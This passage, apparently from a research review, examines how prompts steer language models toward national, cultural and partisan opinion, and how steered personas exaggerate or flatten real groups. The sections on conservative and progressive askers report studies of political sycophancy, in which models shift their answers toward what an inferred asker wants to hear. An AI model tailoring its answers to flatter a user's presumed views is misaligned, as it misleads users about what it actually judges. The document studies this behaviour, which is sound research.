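Wedgwood and colleagues compare models' steered answers with those of real populations. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic for Jordan and Hindi for India. They left out questions that suit a model poorly, such as those about its health or neighbourhood. They used each model's answer in English, with no country named, as the baseline.

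For GPT-5.4, the framing of the request made a large difference:

| Framing | Displacement | Gain | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.341 |
| "I am from X" | 0.166 | 0.007 | 0.336 |
| Answer as if from X | 0.193 | 0.031 | 0.313 |
| Predict how someone from X would answer | 0.261 | 0.073 | 0.270 |

Stating the user's country changed many answers but brought them little closer to the survey results. The reduction in their distance from the survey was only about 4% of the distance they moved. When the researchers asked for a prediction, this share was 28%, but GPT-5.4 still closed only about a fifth of the initial distance of 0.343.

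Asking for a prediction also produced the largest gain for Gemini (0.075) and Qwen (0.034). But Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of these questions and often refused in Arabic, so its results for Arabic-speaking countries are based on fewer answers. Claude's gain was 0.018 or 0.019 however the prompt mentioned the country. The stronger framing moved its answers further (displacement rose from 0.150 to 0.209) but no closer to those of the people concerned.

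The gains also differed between countries, and the ranking looks like the reverse of DiSCo's. With the prediction prompt, Jordan had the largest gain of all 13 settings for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen. Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also ranked high. GPT-5.4 gained an average of 0.114 across Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, 0.093 for India and 0.081 for Russia. Its gains were much smaller for the US (0.025), Canada (0.018) and Great Britain (0.010).

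When the researchers asked Qwen to predict the answers of three countries, its responses moved away from them, with losses of 0.012 for the US, 0.020 for Great Britain and 0.030 for Canada. About 40% of the responses got worse and only a quarter improved. Many of the errors concerned trust, democracy and corruption.

### Why large gains can accompany poor results

How much naming a country in the prompt improves a model's answers depends partly on how far its default answers are from opinion in that country. GPT-5.4's defaults are closer to British than to Jordanian opinion on many questions, particularly about religion. Naming Jordan can therefore correct a large error, while the answers for Britain need only small adjustments, and those that already fit should stay the same.

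The scoring method increases this difference, because Wedgwood and colleagues compare a single answer from the model with the full distribution of human answers. Suppose a model answers "no" by default to a yes-or-no question, and 60% of people in one country also say no, while 95% in another say yes. The model starts at a distance of 0.40 from the first country and cannot improve, since "no" is already the best single answer. It starts at 0.95 from the second and can get to 0.05 by switching to "yes", a gain of 0.90. A gain close to zero for Great Britain may therefore mean that steering failed or that little improvement was possible, and the average does not distinguish between the two.

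DiSCo fits this pattern once its figures are on one scale. The three least-chosen cultures gained more than the four favoured cultures but still ended with lower compliance.

The studies also cover different places. Kenya is the only sub-Saharan African country that Wedgwood and colleagues include, so Ethiopia and Nigeria are missing. Their Indian target consists of people who took the survey in Hindi, which provides little evidence about Assam. Jordan's large gain is therefore not evidence that the cultures at the bottom of DiSCo's ranking would do well on survey questions. The models differ too. GPT-5.4 Nano, the least compliant model in DiSCo, is a smaller relative of the GPT-5.4 that Wedgwood and colleagues tested.

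The tasks probably matter too. A model can get much closer to Jordanian opinion by shifting toward stronger religious belief, but choosing a Northern Nigerian snack requires specific knowledge. GPT-5.4's gain was 0.187 on questions about religion and science, compared with 0.073 overall. Its predictions of trust in institutions were much less accurate. It greatly overestimated Indian respondents' trust and missed the unusually high trust among Chinese respondents, although both countries rank high for overall gain. A country's average over 101 questions can therefore be good even when the model predicts its political attitudes poorly.

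### Countries that prompting moves further away

Cultural prompting can also make a good match worse, as an earlier study of far more countries found. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed five OpenAI models on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The final version, published in September 2024, covers 107 countries and territories. The researchers told each model to answer the map's ten survey questions as an average person born and living in a given country. For every model except GPT-3, the oldest, they used ten wordings of that instruction and averaged the results.

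GPT-4o's default position was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Naming the country lowered the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57, but the effect varied enormously:

| Country or territory | Distance by default | Distance with the country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
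| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

The prompt closed 91% of the gap for Jordan. For Finland, GPT-4o's default was almost exactly aligned with the country's values, but the prompt increased the distance by 2.23 units, so it must have moved the model at least that far. Limited room for improvement can explain a small gain but not a loss this large. It explains Taiwan's result even less well, because the default was far from Taiwan's values and the prompt increased the distance.

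Steering moved GPT-4o closer to the values of 71% of countries and territories, compared with 81% for GPT-4 Turbo. The newer GPT-4o therefore improved in fewer places, although its average remaining distance was lower (1.57 against 1.77). A developer who looked only at the average would see both models improve and miss the 29% of places for GPT-4o, and 19% for GPT-4 Turbo, where steering made no difference or made the match worse.

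These models are all old now, but role-play prompts are still unreliable. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that when models answer as a resident of a country, their answers consistently stop short of that country's position on the map.

### Automatically optimised prompts

Eren and colleagues tested whether poorly written prompts caused the failures. They first repeated Tao and colleagues' analysis on five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of GPT-OSS. By default, all five clustered on the self-expression side of the map, near Western countries. Adding a line such as "You are a citizen of Jordan" lowered the average distance for every model, so the earlier results were not limited to OpenAI's commercial systems.

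Eren and colleagues then optimised the prompts with software called DSPy. One model proposes instructions, and the software keeps those that bring the tested model's answers closest, on average, to the human answers. They optimised the instructions on four fifths of the countries and tested them on the rest, to see whether they also worked for countries not used to choose them. They rotated the groups so that each country was in the test set once.

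The best method used GPT-OSS 120B to propose instructions and searched broadly among them. It did better than the handwritten line for every model except Llama 3.3. When a much smaller model proposed the instructions, the advantage was often small or absent, although Llama 4 improved with every version. Better prompts can therefore reduce the remaining distance, but finding them takes a capable second model, many trial runs and survey data to score the results, all of which an ordinary user who types a country's name lacks.

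The optimised prompts also produced very unequal gains. GPT-OSS 120B moved 4.289 units closer to Jordan but only 0.142 closer to the US. Eren and colleagues suggest that the model was already fairly close to Western countries and that the prompts mainly moved it toward survival values, a shift that helps where the initial mismatch is greatest.

Some countries remained far from their targets even after optimisation, and some prompts made particular countries worse. Eren and colleagues do not name these countries in their discussion, and show the individual results as small maps without listing the remaining distances. The clearest named failures are Taiwan and the four European countries in the table above, but those figures are for GPT-4o with handwritten prompts and may not hold for optimised ones.

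The optimised results also do not show the closest that prompting could bring a model to each country, because the software looks for an instruction that works well on average. For example, if an instruction brought a model four units closer to Jordan but half a unit further from each of four other countries, the total distance would still fall by two units, so the software would score it above an instruction that changed nothing. Finding the limit for Taiwan or Finland would require a separate search for each, scored only on how close the model gets to that population.

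## Left and right: resistance or distance

Comparisons of political positions have the same problem as comparisons of countries. Most models lean left when a prompt gives no context, so they have to move further to give conservative answers than progressive ones. A small shift to the left may therefore only reflect a ceiling, where a model's answers are already as far left as the scale or the target allows. The alternative is resistance, where a model stops further short of one target than another even though both were equally far away and the prompts were equally strong.

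### Conflicting results

An early study suggested that models are easier to steer toward the left. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) gave seven models personas that combined a group with an opinion, such as a political liberal who supports a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. The models wrote statements this person would agree with, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the requested opinion or its opposite. Among models built on Llama 2, the success rate was 81.1% after supervised fine-tuning alone, 87.8% after DPO and 90.3% after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on opinions that surveys associate with liberals and women than on those associated with conservatives and men.

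Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models using Synthetic Personas*, seemed to find the opposite. Four small open models took the Political Compass test while playing each of 200,000 invented characters. The researchers then added "right authoritarian" or "left libertarian" to every description and repeated the test. They reported large shifts toward the right-authoritarian corner and smaller ones toward the left-libertarian corner. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, added three models with at least 70 billion parameters. On an economic scale from −10 to 10, these three moved 4.7 to 5.6 points to the right with the "right authoritarian" label, but only 0.9 to 1.8 points to the left with the "left libertarian" label.

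The small models were much less predictable. The table shows how far each moved on the economic axis, with negative numbers for movement to the left.

| Model | Left-libertarian, 2024 | Left-libertarian, 2025 | Right-authoritarian, 2024 | Right-authoritarian, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.18 | +0.68 | +1.18 | +1.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.16 | −0.74 | +2.19 | +4.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.83 | +2.29 | +1.59 |
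| Zephyr 7B | −1.99 | +1.12 | +1.60 | +1.82 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model to the right in both studies. The effect of the left-libertarian label changed direction for all four models between the first study and the second, which used cleaned-up versions of the character descriptions. In 2024, Mistral and Zephyr moved further left under the left-libertarian label than they moved right under the right-authoritarian one, which is an exception to the main result.

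A shift to the right probably means that small models respond unreliably to this particular label. A ceiling can explain only a small shift to the left, and resistance to the left is unconvincing because two of the models had moved about two points left in the earlier study. The word "libertarian" may add to the confusion, because in American usage it often implies support for free markets. In the 2025 study, all seven models moved in the libertarian direction on the social axis, and the three large ones also moved left on the economic axis.

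The two lines of research also measure different things. Liu and colleagues count how often a model arrives at the requested opinion, while Bernardelle and colleagues measure how far the model moves from where it started. A model that leans left could easily score well on the first measure for liberal opinions and poorly on the second, because it starts close to those opinions.

### Conservative and progressive askers

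Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, compared how far models' answers shift with where they start. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Their main test used the 500 Pew questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. The models answered each question with no introduction, after a line such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," and after a matching line that introduced the asker as a progressive Democrat.

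| | No introduction | Progressive Democrat | Conservative Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the model's answer is closer to Democrats than to Republicans | 70–77% | 85–93% | 14–43% |

The ranges cover the six models. On average, the conservative line brought answers 0.081 closer to Republicans' answers in normalised Wasserstein distance, and the progressive line brought them 0.010 closer to Democrats'. The finding that models accommodate conservatives eight times as much is the ratio of these two gains, not a ratio of displacements.

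A ceiling accounts for much of this ratio. About three quarters of the answers were already closer to Democrats, so the progressive line could only move the remaining quarter to that side. Taking the midpoints of the ranges in the table, it raised the share from about 73.5% to 89%, which is 58% of the possible increase. The conservative line lowered the share to about 28.5%, which is 61% of the possible decrease. These are rough estimates, but measured this way the two shifts are almost equal. The scoring adds a second limit, as it did for Great Britain in the survey comparison. With one answer per question, a model that already gives the best-fitting Democratic answer cannot score any closer to Democrats.

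Törnberg and Schimmel also compared the six models with one another. Those that leaned further left by default moved further right for a conservative asker (r = 0.80) and less far left for a progressive one (r = −0.79). The most left-leaning models were the easiest to move right, as the distance explanation predicts. They should have been the hardest to move right if their left-wing defaults reflected firm commitments.

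The correlation rests on only six models, which weakens it as evidence. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would still turn up about 6% of the time. The correlation is also compatible with a milder form of resistance. Suppose every model covers only 60% of the distance to a conservative target. A model that starts 50 points away would move 30 points, and one that starts 20 points away would move 12. The model furthest to the left would still move most, although both would fall well short. The correlation counts against the idea that left-leaning models are especially resistant to steering, but only the share of the gap closed can show whether they stop short of the target.

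A model's default also does not predict the outcome of every kind of steering. Liu and colleagues found that models were easier to steer toward the opinion they chose by default only 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. However, their prompts stated the desired opinion outright, so a model only had to write a sentence in favour of it. That may be equally easy whether the opinion is near the default or far from it. A prompt that gives the asker's party affiliation instead requires the model to work out which answer goes with it.

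A model's response to a party label may not predict its response to other cues about the user. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas, giving them a description of the user's political group, an opinion from the user, both or neither. A model that responded strongly to the group did not necessarily respond strongly to the opinion. When models received both cues, their answers generally shifted by less than the sum of the two separate shifts. A second cue seems to add less new information when it points the same way as the first.

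### Who models think is asking

The progressive line might also have had little effect because the models were already answering as if a progressive had asked. To test this, Törnberg and Schimmel had the models guess which option the asker wanted to hear before giving their own answer to each of the 30 most partisan questions. With no introduction, the models guessed the Democratic option 75% of the time and the Republican one 11% of the time. The Democratic share rose to only 87% for a progressive asker and fell to 19% for a conservative one. When asked to describe the person behind the question, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure 94% of the time, usually because of the multiple-choice format.

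On this account, a model's default position already includes some steering toward an imagined user. Progressive answers would then seem to need less steering than they actually do, because the test format already supplies some of it.

Other results from the same experiments suggest that this effect is modest. The models placed the imagined asker at 3.9 on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, almost exactly in the middle. Much of their left-wing default also seems to remain when the asker is an ordinary member of the public. When the question came from "an ordinary American" or a retiree, the distance from Democratic answers rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.47 when it came from a conservative Republican. A different asker should have changed the answers noticeably if the models leaned left mainly to please an academic. A model's report of what someone wants to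 hear may also differ from what actually produced its answer.

The same paper identifies a problem with the Political Compass that affects the earlier studies. Agreement counts as right-wing or authoritarian on 36 of the test's 62 statements, and as left-wing or libertarian on only 20. Most of the imbalance is on the social axis. A model that becomes more agreeable whenever it plays a character would therefore shift toward the authoritarian end, whatever the character believes. This tendency could inflate the authoritarian shifts that Bernardelle and colleagues found. It can't explain the shifts to the economic right, because the economic statements are almost evenly balanced.

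### How far models move and where they end up

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) measured both displacement and remaining distance. They gave seven commercial models a 70-question political test ten times under each of 12 personas and ten times with no persona, collecting 63,700 responses. The models had to choose one of five answers to each question, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The personas pushed in four directions (economic left, economic right, social libertarian and social authoritarian), at three intensities each. A typical persona was a paragraph in the system prompt telling the model what it believed.

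The test places answers on scales from 0 to 100. The economic scale runs from market to left-wing positions, and the society scale from tradition to progress. The targets are the ends of these scales. The table gives average results for the most intense personas.

| Persona | Displacement | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.76 | 7.85 |
| Economic right | 51.97 | 11.48 |
| Social libertarian | 25.50 | 27.27 |
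| Social authoritarian | 49.30 | 17.09 |

On the economic scale, right-wing personas moved the models further, but left-wing personas brought them closer to the target. Bućan and colleagues attribute this to six of the seven models starting on the left, which gave them further to go when steered right. The seventh, Grok 4.3, started slightly to the right of the midpoint, at 45.8.

Neither column shows what share of the gap the personas closed, and that share can't be calculated from the displacement column because it includes movement on both scales. It can be estimated from the remaining distance and an assumed starting point. If the average default score was 60, the left-wing persona closed about 80% of a 40-point gap and the right-wing persona about 81% of a 60-point gap. If it was 70, the figures would be 74% and 84%. The right-wing persona's larger remaining distance (11.48, compared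 with 7.85 for the left-wing persona) is therefore not evidence that the models resisted right-wing economics.

Distance from the target does not explain the social results. All seven models started in the progressive half of the society scale, so they had further to move under the authoritarian persona. But they ended within about 17 points of the authoritarian target, compared with 27 points from the libertarian one.

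Part of the reason may be that the personas match the scale poorly, since someone who wants the state to stay out of private life may not want traditions to change. The test's separate scale for liberty and authority fits these personas better. The average default on that scale was about 56, close to the middle. The authoritarian persona lowered it to about 6, closing 89% of the 56-point gap to that end of the scale. The libertarian persona raised it by 29 points to about 85, closing 67% of the 44-point gap to the other end. The gaps are too similar for distance to explain the whole difference in these percentages. These models took up authoritarian positions more fully than libertarian ones, which is the opposite of what resistance to authoritarian views would produce.

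As with the Political Compass, the targets are not the opinions of any real group. Few voters hold the most extreme view on every question, so a model that scores near the end of a scale may be exaggerating the views of the people it is meant to represent.

### When stronger prompts have weaker effects

A more extreme persona did not always produce more extreme answers. On the economic scale, five of the seven models gave less left-wing answers under the most intense left-wing persona than under the middle one. For three of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-5 and Grok 4.3, total displacement across the two scales fell as well. Here the effort curves went beyond saturation, or levelling off, and reversed, as they did for some of the models that Miehling and colleagues tested.

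The models chose the neutral option 38% of the time with no persona but only 2% of the time under the most extreme left-wing one, so they were not retreating into neutral answers. Simple imitation of the prompt also fits poorly, because a model that only mirrored the persona should have kept moving as the language grew stronger. Bućan and colleagues suggest that safety training might limit extreme answers, or that the models were reaching the edge of what they had learned, but their data cannot confirm either explanation.

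The questions may also contribute to the saturation. The most intense persona describes all wealth as theft and accepts only collective ownership. Someone with those beliefs could reject proposals to tax or regulate private companies because they don't go far enough, and the test would record this as a move to the right. Saturation would count as resistance only if it appeared on one side and persisted with differently worded personas and questions. This experiment used only one wording for each persona.

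### Combinations that models rarely reach

Personas that pushed the models along one scale usually moved them along the other too. The models' answers clustered in the left-progressive and right-traditional parts of the map, with few in the left-traditional or right-progressive parts. Many people hold such mixed views. In the Pew data that Liu and colleagues used, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

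The gaps could have arisen because none of the 12 personas described these combinations. So Bućan and colleagues wrote four new personas, including a "Faithful Distributist" for the traditional left and an "Open-Market Modernist" for the progressive right, and ran each five times per model. All seven models still ended closer, on average, to the left-progressive and right-traditional corners than to the two mixed corners, by 5.8 to 12.9 points.

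Starting positions explain only some of this. A model that starts at 65 on both scales is on average about 71 points from the left-progressive and right-traditional corners and 74 from the mixed ones, a difference of about three points before any steering.

The range of positions also varied widely between models. Bućan and colleagues joined each model's four average positions into a quadrilateral and calculated its area. The quadrilateral covered 23% to 33% of the map for Grok, Qwen, Kimi and GPT-5, but only 11% to 13% for Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. The true limits could be wider, because four prompts test only four directions.

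A second set of personas combined economic views with views on state authority and never mentioned tradition or progress. The authoritarian-right persona had the off-target effect of moving every model into the traditional half of the society scale. The authoritarian-left persona left them all in the progressive half. The models seem to link support for authority to different social values depending on the economic views that accompany it.

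Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found a similar pattern with a different questionnaire, the Political Compass. They gave it to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of language, wording and format for each persona. For each statement, they checked whether the model's most likely answer leaned in the direction expected of the persona. Random answers would do so half the time. The table averages the results for seven models, excluding the smallest, which performed at chance throughout.

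| Persona | Economic answers in the requested direction | Social answers in the requested direction |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 70% | 79% |
| Libertarian right | 68% | 63% |
| Authoritarian left | 74% | 48% |
| Authoritarian right | 62% | 67% |

The models followed the "left" half of the authoritarian-left persona well but expressed the "authoritarian" half no more often than chance. Distance cannot explain this, because both authoritarian personas required the same models to move from the same starting point toward the same end of the social axis, and the right-wing one worked on two thirds of the statements. Refusals cannot explain it either, because a search found refusal phrases in only 0.04% of the written explanations for these answers.

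It is less clear that the models were wrong. Playing an authoritarian leftist, Gemma 3 27B rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to class solidarity. The Political Compass scores that answer as libertarian, but many authoritarian socialists would presumably give the same answer. The test that Bućan and colleagues used has a related weakness. Some of its questions count toward several scales, so certain mixed positions may be hard to reach with any set of answers.

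The earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues avoids this objection because it scores one stated opinion at a time. On political topics, the models wrote statements supporting the requested opinion 92.5% of the time when it was typical of the persona's group and 75.9% when it was unusual, such as a liberal supporting higher military spending. The same opinions appeared in both conditions with the groups switched, so neither the difficulty of an opinion nor its distance from the default explains the drop. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which almost never failed with typical opinions, succeeded only 83.5% of the time with unusual ones. These models are old, but the result supports the idea that a group label can pull a model back toward the stereotype even when the prompt includes an opinion that contradicts it.

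### What would count as resistance

An asymmetry alone does not show resistance. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), wording that favoured the "pro" side of a topic moved nine models' answers by 0.74 points, while wording that favoured the "anti" side moved them by 0.23. The paper notes that its design cannot show whether the difference comes from the models' starting positions or from greater sensitivity to one kind of wording.

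One solution is to choose questions on which the model starts halfway between the two targets. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) includes this kind of comparison for triage dilemmas. In 44% of cases where models had no default preference between the two options, they were still significantly easier to push toward one of them. A model can therefore be easier to steer in one direction even when both targets are equally far away. A political version would use questions on which a model's default answer is equally far from those of Democrats and Republicans.

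Another way to separate the two explanations is to test a model that leans right by default. If distance explains the gap, the model should move further when steered left. If models resist conservative positions as such, it should still fall short when steered right. None of the six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested leaned right by default, so this test cannot be run on their data.

Either test would need targets from surveys of real people, because using the end of a scale as the target may give exaggerated answers better scores. It would also need several wordings of the prompt for each side, equal in length and detail. Researchers should record refusals separately, since a developer's policy on neutrality may lead a model to answer one side's supporters more often than the other's. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) found this for questions about abortion.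 The same design would work for fine-tuning, with equal numbers of training examples from Democrats and Republicans instead of equal prompts.

Suppose a model starts at a distance of 0.30 from both parties' answers. With equally detailed prompts, it ends 0.10 from Democrats and 0.20 from Republicans, and longer prompts do not narrow the difference. The difference could still come from a lack of knowledge about Republicans. But if the model gets within 0.10 of Republicans' answers when asked to predict them as an outside observer, it would count as resistance, because the model has the knowledge and fails to use it when asked to take their side.

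## Caricature: when the model moves but gets people wrong

A steered model can move in the requested direction, and even get close to its target, but still misrepresent the people it is supposed to portray. This happens in at least four ways, and a test that detects one can miss the others.

A model exaggerates when it gives too much weight to the traits that set a group apart. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) had GPT-4 write online forum comments as different kinds of people. On the topic of computers and electronics, the comments it wrote as "a person" were about computers, while those it wrote as "a nonbinary person" were about identity and LGBTQ+ activism.

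Flattening removes disagreement within a group. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked models what it is like to be non-binary in the United States. The models often gave the same complaint, that other people ignore one's pronouns. Non-binary participants gave more varied answers, and one reported using both "he" and "they".

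A model can also describe a group as outsiders see it. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a visually impaired person's views on immigration, it wrote about being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. That sounds like a sighted person's idea of how blindness affects political opinions.

Finally, a model can give the right answer for stereotyped reasons. For example, it might assume that rural people don't understand climate science and so correctly predict that a rural voter opposes a fuel tax, when the voter's real concern is a long drive to work. Wu, Nian and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?*, examined the reasoning that models write out before answering questions from a test of social bias. Stereotypes were much more common before wrong answers, but they also appeared before some correct ones.

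Multiple-choice surveys cannot detect this last problem because they record no reasons. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) had three models label 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hateful and list the words that justified each label. Most personas improved Mistral Medium's labels, but its word lists generally corresponded less closely to the words human annotators had highlighted. But personas made Qwen3 32B worse at labelling and usually at choosing words too, and they changed GPT-OSS 120B very little. The dataset does not record which groups the annotators belonged to, so a mismatch is only weak evidence of stereotyping.

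### How an average hides a minority

Suppose a survey asks whether adult children should live near their parents, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows an invented group with a reputation for close families and two models that imitate it.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real group | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 4.0 |
| Flattening model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4.0 |
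| Exaggerating model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.0 |

The flattening model matches the group's average exactly, but it never answers "strongly disagree," which is the answer a fifth of the group gives. A researcher who compared only averages would conclude that steering had worked perfectly.

Accuracy, the share of individual respondents whose answers a model predicts correctly, has a different weakness. Choosing the more accurate model can mean choosing one that leaves out minority views. The exaggerating model leaves them out and is right 60% of the time. A model that gave each answer as often as the group does, without knowing who holds which view, would be right only 44% of the time (0.2² + 0.2² + 0.6²).

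Comparing the whole distributions reveals both errors, with a total variation distance of 0.8 for the flattening model and 0.4 for the exaggerating one. But this requires many answers from the model per question. An experiment that records only one cannot detect flattening, because one answer has no spread.

### The first measures

*CoMPosT* defines caricature by two conditions. The text must be recognisably different from what the model writes for an unspecified person, which Cheng and colleagues test with a classifier. It must also exaggerate. To measure this, they construct an axis that runs from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona, and calculate where each text falls on it:

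exaggeration = [ position(persona on topic) − position(anyone on topic) ] ÷ [ position(persona, no topic) − position(anyone on topic) ]

A score of 0 means the comment reads like anyone's comment on the topic, and a score of 1 means it reads like what the model writes about the persona when given no topic. Among 15 personas in the forum setting, scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative ones. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones.

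The score is easy to use because it requires no human data, but it doesn't show whether real members of the group would also have mentioned their identity. It can also miss stereotypes. A woman simulated by GPT-4 praised her new vacuum cleaner, but the persona had a low caricature score.

Wang and colleagues collected answers from 3,200 participants in the United States. For each of 16 identities, some participants answered as members of the group, and others answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then tested which set four models' answers resembled more. On the question about life in America, when the models answered as a non-binary person, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers in 16 of 24 comparisons. When they answered as a person with impaired vision, this was true in 18 of 24.

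Wang and colleagues trace both problems to training. Web text rarely records its author's identity, so a model learns about "a blind person" from anyone who uses the phrase, including many sighted writers. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, which discourages variety. In 100 responses to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of five possible positions. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, did not solve this because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied as people's. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" often brought the answers closer to those of group members, but not all the way.

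### When more detail makes the imitation worse

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models caricature people less when a longer prompt replaces a bare label with information about a particular person. The study covered 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 US presidential election. Six models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek replied to the same posts that these people had replied to. One prompt gave only a score for the user's political leaning, while the other gave the username, the profile text and 30 of the user's own posts.

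The longer prompt made the models much more partisan. When DeepSeek imitated Republican users, the share of its replies that supported Republicans rose from about 45% to 95%. When it imitated neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. Nudo and colleagues classed users as Republican if their posts averaged above 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. Someone with one pro-Republican post for every two neutral ones would count as Republican, so replies that are 95% partisan can be far more one-sided than the user's own posts.

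The style changed as well. About 13% of the human replies contained emojis and 4% contained hashtags, while over 49% of Mistral's replies included such markers. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did, and hashtags such as #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024 up to 10 to 15 times as often. About 5% of the human replies were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive others away. Google's models exceeded that level with the longer prompt, although nobody had asked for toxic replies. The 100-character limit on replies may have encouraged slogans, but it applied to both prompts, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

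Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, identified which parts of a persona cause the exaggeration. They based personas on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey. Each persona listed the respondent's background, ideology, party and vote, and included lines such as "You love Democrats" if the respondent had rated the party at 90 or more out of 100. The personas then rated both parties on the same scale.

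With the full description, the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other party was 15 points larger than in the survey. Removing the "love" and "hate" lines brought the gap into line with the survey, and also removing the party and vote made it smaller than in the survey.

Even without those lines, the personas still attributed almost every good trait to their own party and almost every bad one to the other. This changed only when the researchers also removed the line stating the person's party. In a simulated social network, personas with the full description formed almost no ties across party lines, whereas such ties make up 21.5% of connections among US state legislators on Twitter. No version of the persona matched all the benchmarks.

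Michailidis and colleagues suggest the problem is salience. A survey records a view on every question, including ones the respondent rarely thinks about, and a prompt turns each view into an instruction that always applies. They also added "You love soccer" to half the personas and "You hate soccer" to the other half. Political polarisation did not fall, so adding an unrelated preference was not enough to make the personas' politics less dominant.

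### How training and prompts erase differences

Fine-tuning can have the opposite effect, making personas from different cultures sound alike. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) trained six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, then tested them on 31 questions using personas based on 80 other respondents per country. It used two scores from 0 to 100. The alignment score measures how close a persona's answer is to the real person's, and the diversity score measures how much personas from different countries differ.

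| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 | 37.9 |
| Different options chosen per question | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 | 3.6 |

Alignment scores rose in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, so a developer who tracked only that score would see improvement. But on a question about trusting people of another nationality, nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "Do not trust very much" every time. Only 26.9% of respondents gave that answer, while 53.8% chose "Trust somewhat". The alignment score partly hides this because, on a four-point scale, an answer one step away from the respondent's still earns two thirds of a point.

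Prompts can exaggerate or understate the differences between countries. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures how far each country's answers diverge from the all-country average, then divides the models' figure by the human one. At 100%, simulated countries differ as much as real ones. Four open models answered questions from the World Values Survey and a personality test. When the prompt named only the country, the ratio was between 184% and 501%. With detailed personas that covered work, religion, personality and hobbies, it was between 14% and 59%.

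The second result partly reflects how the researchers wrote the personas. They drew the traits from the same list for every country, which made the simulated populations similar from the start. Flattening may partly explain the first result. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another say yes to a question. If a model answers yes for everyone in the first and no for everyone in the second, it erases the disagreement within each country and makes the two countries look like opposites. Models tend to concentrate their answers in this way. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* reports much less variety within simulated populations than within real ones.

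Ordinary distance measures barely change when differences between countries are lost. Chae and colleagues replaced each country's answers in the human survey data with the average of all six countries. This erased every national difference, but the resulting error was only 9% of the median error in the models' own answers. The detailed personas had the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence from human answers in six of eight comparisons, yet they flattened national differences the most in all eight.

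### Whether some groups fare worse

Michailidis and colleagues cite a recent study by Nudo and colleagues as evidence that models caricature right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, so the two papers are not independent support for the claim. Nudo and colleagues call the tendency consistent but give no overall figure for its size. Their most direct evidence is that DeepSeek overused political hashtags slightly more in Republican replies. When the prompt included a user's own posts, the models generally produced highly partisan replies for both parties.

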